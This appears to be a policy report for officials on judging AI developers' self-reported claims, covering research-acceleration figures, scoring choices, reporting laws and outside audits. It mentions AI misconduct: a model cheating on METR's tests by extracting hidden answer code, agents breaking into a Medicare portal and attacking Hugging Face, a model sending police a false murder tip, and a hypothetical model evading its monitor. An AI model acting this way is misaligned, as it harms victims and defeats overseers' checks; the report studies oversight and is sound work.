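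Anthropic had already left AISI out of pre-release testing when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had never before missed this testing for an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Koopman says the company appears to have followed the White House's request, though the public doesn't know when officials made it. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, so there is little reason to think it was punishing AISI for reporting what Mythos 5 had done in July.

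The request has not completely cut off AISI's access. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, and OpenAI says it also had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. British officials played down the request's effect. But going second can still limit AISI's work, because testing time before a release is short. If a developer allowed 30 days and the Americans used 25, AISI would have five. That would leave less time for AISI, which publishes its findings, than for the American testers, who mostly do not.

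AISI could do little about this, because developers give it access voluntarily. The US road safety agency, by comparison, can buy a car, crash it and publish the result whether or not the manufacturer likes it. AISI can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release or with the classifiers off. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" made its testing possible, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting developers, even if they never threaten it.

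AISI does not seem to have held back so far. It published findings in July and September that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI has kept working with it. But voluntary access also distorts the public record. All three models in the reported Zero Energy results were OpenAI's. An official judging developers by AISI's published findings could easily conclude that OpenAI's models were the most dangerous, when OpenAI may simply have been the company that let AISI test them.

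## How to weigh claims that cannot be tested

Even a tester with unlimited access to a model couldn't find out how much of its developer's research the model does. That depends on how the company's staff spend their time, and only the company has those records. Officials need to know because AI that speeds up AI research leaves them less time to prepare for each new danger. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached it, but in September 2026 both published figures on how much of their research AI does.

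### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is Anthropic's term for level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at level 5, which is full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

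Anthropic's own models did the rating. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages. Close direction can be hard to distinguish from supervision, so a lenient rater could change the result substantially. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on another 70%. If the rater counted one in ten of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the reported share of work led by Claude would rise to 27%. Leniency is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both months.

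Claude leading 26% of the work also doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. Suppose the shares measure the time people would have needed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% on which Claude collaborates also went 1.5 times as fast, research would go about 1.9 times as fast overall. Both results are consistent with the headline figure, so an official who wants to know the pace of research needs a different number.

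OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort rather than results, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful.

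The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This shows that the research isn't fully automated, but it doesn't refute the claim, because interns need help too. OpenAI adds that people still set the priorities and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures.

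Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had put all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Both statements could be true, especially as OpenAI was using a stronger model, Astra, internally by August. But the company had different incentives in each case, because crossing the threshold would have called for more safeguards, while reaching the intern goal gave it a success to announce. An official who hears both claims should ask what result would have put a model over the threshold.

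### Whether the research is going faster

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's estimates then rose. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

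Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power between 12 August and 29 October. During that period it also saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI.

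METR's estimate does not contradict Anthropic's August report, because the two compare different things. METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, measured on Anthropic's own index of test scores. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making the research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is still less than double.

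METR's evidence is much better than a company's word, but the public can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing "We redacted a lot". He said explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

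The measurement itself is also open to doubt, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on vaguer ones, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

The most dramatic number comes from informal Slack polls and is the least reliable. Employees said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

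People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a 2025 experiment in which METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a randomly chosen set of their tasks. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, but believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up, but that the experiment's method no longer gives reliable results. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to do them without it.

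Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that AI improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 2%, which then produces 0.4%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to 12.5%. If the loop were five times stronger, each 10% improvement would produce another 10%, and the gains would not shrink.

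In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion lists Naam's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. AI can automate only short pieces of research, each further gain takes more money and computing power, and in September there was no sign that progress had sped up. Later evidence has undermined the last reason, but Naam could hardly have known. As thezvi acknowledges, anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration shows up clearly only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

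METR's report doesn't refute Naam's other reasons, because a company can double its research pace with a self-improvement loop that is far too weak to cause runaway progress. Based on the same report, thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam concedes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Officials can accept that research at Anthropic has sped up without accepting either forecast.

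### How scoring choices make a headline number

Even when an outsider runs a test, the scoring rules can determine the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

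| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so it would be shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer if cheating counts as success.

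Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had given it, so the independent tester also relied on the developer.

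A developer measuring itself has even more choices about how to do it. In one Anthropic study, models chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked the 129 moments in the study because the human's choice left room for improvement, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* points out. The company also reported an eightfold increase in code, then admitted that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Officials should ask for the result under every reasonable scoring rule, and be suspicious if the company has calculated it under only one.

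### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long had to use reports they can't verify. Many grade them with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War and NATO still uses in a similar form. The analyst gives the source a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the information a number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. An F or a 6 means the analyst has no basis for judging.

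Grading the source and the claim separately stops an official from believing an unlikely story because it came from a trusted company, or rejecting a likely one because the company has an interest in it. The source grade should also depend on the subject. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins was fairly good on what had happened but wrong about why, so an official might give the company a B for its logs and a C for its explanations. A claim needs independent confirmation to get a grade of 1. METR's report can't provide that for the 26% figure, because METR used Anthropic's data and measured something else.

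Analysts find it hard to grade a source and its information separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied US Army intelligence reports in the 1960s, found that most had matching grades for the two, such as B2 or C3, which suggests that judgements of the source influenced judgements of the information. In 1975 Michael Samet found that Army officers differed widely over how likely a report with a given grade was to be true. An official can reduce both problems by having one person grade the source and another the claim, and by writing a probability beside the grades.

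### Asking rivals the same questions

Officials can also ask OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions separately, before either has seen the other's answers. Officials can't compare the companies' September figures, because one measures the share of work that AI leads and the other measures how often people step in. Each company could calculate the other's measure from its own records.

Narrower questions leave companies less room to choose flattering definitions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking what proportion of changes to a company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether its models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It suggests publishing summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details in private. A company could still answer falsely,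 but it would have to misstate a fact in its own records, which is riskier than stretching the meaning of a word like "leads".

If the two companies' answers differ sharply, officials know what to investigate next. Agreement is less informative, because both companies wanted investors to believe that AI makes research cheaper and both had called for a slower pace. Both also used AI to rate AI's work, so they could have made the same error.

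### Keeping score of forecasts

Officials may be able to test a forecast later, even if they can't today, if they record it with a probability, a date and a way of deciding whether it came true. They can then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anthropic said there was an 80% chance that Claude would lead half of the company's research by June 2027. It would score 0.04 if that happened and 0.64 if it didn't. If the company privately put the chance at 30%, it could expect to score about 0.46 by claiming 80%, but 0.21 by honestly reporting 30%.

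A record like this takes years to build. A company whose "80%" forecasts come true only 60% of the time still has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight of its first ten right. A company may also accept a bad score next year in return for the decision it wants now. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored in time to be useful.

Even a near-term forecast can be hard to score. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate implies a speedup of 1.6 times, which would make his forecast too low, but the bottom of METR's range would make it correct. In this case the companies' alarming accounts held up somewhat better than an independent expert's forecast, which should worry officials who discount everything a developer says about its own progress.

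Officials can immediately compare developers' claims with predictions from panels of outside forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Most of these forecasters have no product to sell, but they see only public evidence, and some of their predictions have been far too cautious. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

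Officials would therefore do better to show the company the panel's forecast and ask what it knows that the panel doesn't than to assume that the panel is right and the company is exaggerating. If the company can point to results from an unreleased model, officials can examine them. Otherwise, they have little reason to prefer the company's forecast.

### Hearing from current and former staff

Employees can contradict their company's claims. An engineer knows whether Claude really led a project or whether colleagues spent a week fixing its work. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from stopping certain employees from reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act, and from punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

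The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researchers who use Claude all day, and know best how much it does, may not qualify. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone who merely thinks the 26% figure is inflated would struggle to meet that test, though the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Other staff can still use California's general protections for reporting illegal conduct.

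Former staff are freer to talk, but they have views of their own. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, has said between 10% and 50%. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". These people have seen more than an official has, but an official cannot check any of these statements. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

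Officials will learn more by asking former staff what they saw than by asking how worried they are. For example, emails or a second witness could confirm an answer about whether anyone skipped a test to meet a launch date. Someone who gave up millions of dollars to leave has shown sincerity, but may still have misunderstood a project they didn't work on, and their knowledge goes out of date within months.

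### One claim on an assessment sheet

An official could put the 26% claim through a sheet like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the company assert? | In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| Who measured it? | Anthropic, using its own models and internal records |
| What would falsify it? | Outside raters grade a random sample of the same records and find a much lower share |
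| Who gains? | Anthropic, from a high figure with investors and from a low one under its own safety rules |
| What independent evidence exists? | METR found faster progress and attributed most of it to AI, but did not confirm the 26% |
| Grade | C2: fairly reliable source, probably true |
| Confidence | High that Claude does much more than in February; moderate that it leads roughly a quarter; low that full automation is near |

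The entry on who gains is hard to fill in because Anthropic's incentives conflict. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's call to slow the industry down. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, according to thezvi. That gives Anthropic a reason to understate its progress.

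With this evidence, an official could responsibly plan for models, at least at Anthropic, to improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. A safety assessment that used to stay current for a year might now last six months. The evidence doesn't justify telling ministers that AI will soon be building itself, or that Naam has ruled that out.

Officials could most easily raise their confidence by reading what Anthropic removed from METR's report. McCandlish objected to handing rivals a roadmap, which is a much weaker reason to withhold the full version from a few officials who would read it under confidentiality. Officials could also have outside raters grade a few hundred of the records behind the 26% figure.

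## Reports that the law requires

Officials can ask Anthropic for the passages it removed from METR's report, but the company is free to refuse. Laws in California and the European Union limit this freedom, and New York's law will do so from 1 January 2027.

Even without a reporting law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency on a matter within its authority commits a crime, even in a voluntary meeting. But a company that keeps quiet about a problem usually breaks no law unless it had a duty to disclose it. A reporting law creates that duty. It also lets the government set the questions, rather than leaving executives to choose what to include in a briefing.

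Because every company above the threshold must file a report, officials can also treat a missing one as a bad sign.

### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The United States had a national reporting duty for less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to tell the federal government about the models' training, who held their weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's answers), and the results of red-team tests. According to Kolt and colleagues, the duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

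Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so Trump could end it without Congress.

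### California, New York and the EU

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states now require the same safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk.

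The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes ways to meet them. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar companies, if their models have a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
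| What they report | Safety framework, a report on each new model, critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus registration every two years | Safety framework, a detailed report on each model they market, serious incidents |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
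| Deadline for other reports | New models: by release. Internal use: every three months, or another reasonable schedule | New models: by release. Internal use: every three months | Model report: normally by release |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries | Most of what the AI Office receives |
| What the recipient may verify | No stated right to inspect | No set method of checking, but the office can make rules | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
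| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a news summary.

Of the three recipients, only the European Commission has a clear right to seek information beyond what a company reports. It could send binding requests for information from 2 August 2026. A request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

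The penalties also differ enormously. Suppose an honest report would cause a delay costing a developer $20 million. California's $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from hiding the problem, even if it were certain to pay. The Commission could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, which would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was more than about 3%. A company may fear bad publicity or angry investors more than California's fine, but it would face them only if somebody discovered what it had hidden.

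California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the ways legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and let companies send their internal risk assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Although California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes supporters who said the expert report behind the bill rested on the idea of "trust but verify", the final law relies much more on trust than on verification.

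In another change, legislators sensibly exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Without this exemption, a careful company might have avoided giving the state any estimate that could later prove wrong.

SB 53's ban on false statements covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, including statements outside the required reports. That wording could cover what an executive tells officials in a private briefing in Washington, although California's attorney general would have to learn what the executive said before acting on it.

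### Which incidents companies must report

Most of the incidents that governments learned of late in 2026 would probably not have counted under SB 53. Its list of critical safety incidents has four entries:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, on the law's scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage
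- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Anthropic's model deceived the Philadelphia police, not Anthropic, when it sent them the false murder tip. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to requiring a report, because the agents were using an unauthorised message board. But OpenAI could still have argued that the agents weren't trying to deceive the company or that the risk of a catastrophe hadn't risen.

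If SB 53 had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, instead of the 29 it took to tell the victim. New York's limit is shorter, at 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's. But SB 53's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so the law would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. The report would have gone to an American state office, and neither state's law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

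The European Code is broader. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even when they involve unreleased models. This requirement might have covered the Hugging Face attack, depending on how the AI Office interprets "serious".

### One confidential summary, step by step

The most unusual duty in SB 53 concerns models that a company uses internally. A hypothetical example shows how much officials would learn about these models.

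Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. The developer has promised in its safety framework to check whether such a model can get past the systems that monitor it. Its engineers run 400 trials, and the model gets past the monitor in three, all of them among the 20 trials in which it had a new tool. The monitor therefore failed 15% of the time in the setting that resembles what the developer plans to do. The engineers write this up in 80 pages.

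The company then has to send the state a summary. A manager writes four pages, reporting that "monitoring was effective in more than 99% of trials" and that the remaining risk is low. The percentage is correct, and many people at the company may sincerely agree that the risk is low, but the summary leaves out the new tool.

The manager uploads the summary to a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* appears under the name of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which wrote the April bulletin that repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summary, and the public can't obtain it under the state's public records law.

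SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, and lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Neither provision mentions these summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 covers only incidents. Cal OES may have other powers it could use, but a developer meets its duty by sending the summaries, even if nobody reads them.

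An employee who did read the summary could check some of it without the company's help. They could check whether the company had assessed everything its published framework promised and whether its account had changed since the last quarter. If the company was telling investors that AI led 25% of its research, the employee could look for an explanation of how people supervised that work. When the company released the model, the employee could compare the summary with the public report.

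Officials at Cal OES could not check the 99%, because the law gives them no stated right to see the 80 pages, question the engineers or test the model. The attorney general could sue over a misleading summary and seek the records in court, but would need some reason to suspect that the summary was misleading. SB 53 requires a company that removes passages from a document it publishes to keep the full version for five years, but it has no similar rule for the assessment behind a confidential summary.

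Staffing would limit even the simple checks. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the channels for incident reports and summaries. The state justice department, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) argues that disclosure works only if the agency has the expertise and capacity to identify the information that matters and verify it. Two people in an emergency office are unlikely to have both. Sending them all 80 pages would also be risky, because a thief who stole the full assessment would learn how to defeat the company's monitor. It would probably be better to let a more specialised body, such as CAISI, read the full assessments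 on the company's premises.

### What the laws leave to the company

Kwon and Casper found that the state laws leave several important decisions to developers. Under both laws, a company should review its risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so a company could treat a year of daily use by its researchers as an extended experiment. Developers also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

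Companies must publish reports on new models only when they make those models available to others. In the EU, too, developers must submit the most detailed reports only for models they place on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the safety framework, which describes the company's general procedures. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most models that companies use internally, but nobody has tested this yet.

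The Commission's stronger powers only partly solve the problem, because its officials have to suspect that an internal model exists before they can request its records. New York will learn which companies to watch through its registration requirement, but companies don't have to list their internal models when they register.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies exactly what a developer should disclose about internal use. Their own list includes how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models, who may use them, and how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. A regulator could have caught the misleading summary in the example by also asking for the failure rate in each setting the company tested. Charnock and colleagues also suggest reporting certain test scores every 90 days or after each major update, whichever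 comes first, so that a company could not wait months to report a large jump in ability.

One case shows why outsiders should test the safeguards too. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several weaknesses that the company did not know about. An honest summary written before that exercise would have left them out.

New York could close some of these gaps without a new law, since the office that runs the RAISE Act can make rules. The office could write a standard form with specific questions. The department it belongs to also supervises banks and insurers, which have reported on their own risks for years.

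### When banks measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which European countries began to apply in 2007, a bank could get permission to use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, and capital is expensive, so banks gained by being optimistic. For example, under the standard assumptions for a corporate loan, a bank needed about €9.2 million of capital for a €100 million loan if it put the yearly chance of default at 2%, but about €7.4 million if it put the chance at 1%.

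*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) tested whether this affected what banks reported. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older, simpler rules. This let the researchers compare the two groups. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the older rules, even though the banks needed less capital for them.

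Honest error could explain part of this, because the financial crisis of 2008 surprised almost everyone. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates showed.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks' estimates of the chance that the same borrower would default, using large American loans that several banks had made together. The estimates should have been close, but banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to report lower ones. Across a whole portfolio, the difference could be as large as one percentage point.

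Neither study had to show that a bank had lied. A bank can choose a mild run of past years or a favourable assumption and defend each choice separately. The manager in the AI example did much the same by averaging the 20 worrying trials with 380 reassuring ones.

Regulators continued to accept the banks' models but came to rely on them less. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of models at 65 banks and ordered thousands of corrections. Under international rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total measured risk also can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. An AI regulator could borrow both ideas by inspecting companies' assessments and requiring some minimum safeguards for every AI model above a certain level of ability, regardless of the developer's assessment.

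AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked the way banks' estimates of default can. Borrowers default every year, so researchers could check thousands of estimates against what happened, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If a company puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year and the true figure is 3%, there is still about a 54% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and the company will seem to have been right. Developers also don't normally assess one another's unreleased models, so a regulator can't repeat Plosser and Santos's comparison.

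Developers may have less reason than banks to understate risk in their reports. A bank automatically saved money when it lowered its risk estimate, but SB 53 doesn't automatically restrict a company that reports a high risk. The company's own framework may still require expensive safeguards above some threshold, and a worried official can cause delays.

Regulators could get data more like the banking evidence by asking developers to report events that happen often enough to count. A developer could report how many times its monitors raised an alarm, how many of those alarms its staff investigated, and how often an agent left its test environment. Officials could compare these numbers between quarters and ask about sudden changes. Reporting them might tempt a company to make its monitors less sensitive, so officials would also need to know the monitors' settings.

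### The American AI Security Act

Congress could weaken the state laws before anyone knows how well they work. ML Strategies describes a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would require some transparency nationally but override state laws on AI development for three years.

Another bill would go further than either state by requiring access to the models themselves. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological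 or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace this kind of review, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do it. He is right on the first point, because a developer can still decline voluntary testing.

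Critics could fairly call the bill a licensing system, which Trump expressly declined to create in his June order. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing can protect established companies from competition and is hard for governments to supervise. Whether the bill would burden smaller companies depends largely on which models the Commerce Department decides to cover. The largest developers, though, already face something close to licensing. When the government asked for GPT-5.6 to be held back, it published no standard and set no fixed deadline. A law would at least give companies published rules and a deadline.

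The deadline protects a company from an endless review, but it also gives the company a reason to stall. A developer that took three weeks to answer each question could release its model when the deadline passed, even if the review was unfinished. American merger law deals with a similar problem by extending the waiting period when regulators ask for more documents. The period then ends some time after the companies have supplied them. The AI bill would be much stronger with a similar rule.

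The government could also miss deadlines because it had too much to do. If six developers each released four models a year, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at any time, or four if every review took 60 days. Each substantial modification would add another review. Good tests can take months to build, so the NSA would have to prepare most of them before the models arrived.

The choice of the NSA is harder to judge. The agency is probably better than any other in the US at keeping secrets and testing hacking ability, but as a spy agency it might prefer to use a dangerous ability quietly rather than tell a company to remove it. Including another agency, such as CAISI, in each review would reduce this risk.

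The bill may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. According to MeriTalk, a review begins when a company is about to release a model or deploy a modified one, so internal use would be reviewed only if the final text counts it as deployment.

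## Outside auditors, and who chooses and pays them

Under the American AI Security Act, NSA testers would have a model for a month or two, and they might never see one that its developer uses only internally. An outside auditor could learn much more by working with the company's own records, staff and systems. In the case of the invented developer whose summary hid three monitoring failures, an auditor could read the full assessment that Cal OES never saw, ask the engineers what the failures had in common, and rerun the 20 trials with the new tool.

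An audit helps officials only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. When the developer selects and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next year, the auditor also has an interest in what officials hear. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year in profit from one developer. If a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the client each year, it can expect $4.5 million in future profit. A strict auditor with a 60% chance can expect only $750,000. This difference gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the developer makes a threat.

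An evaluator that charges nothing can face similar pressure, since it needs the company's permission to continue its work. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's consent to extend its investigation of the company's break-ins.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

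The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves. No reports from the four layers go to the government, so an official would have to ask to see one. The directors should be more detached than the managers who built the model, but they also have to think about shareholders, who could lose money if a bad report delayed a release.

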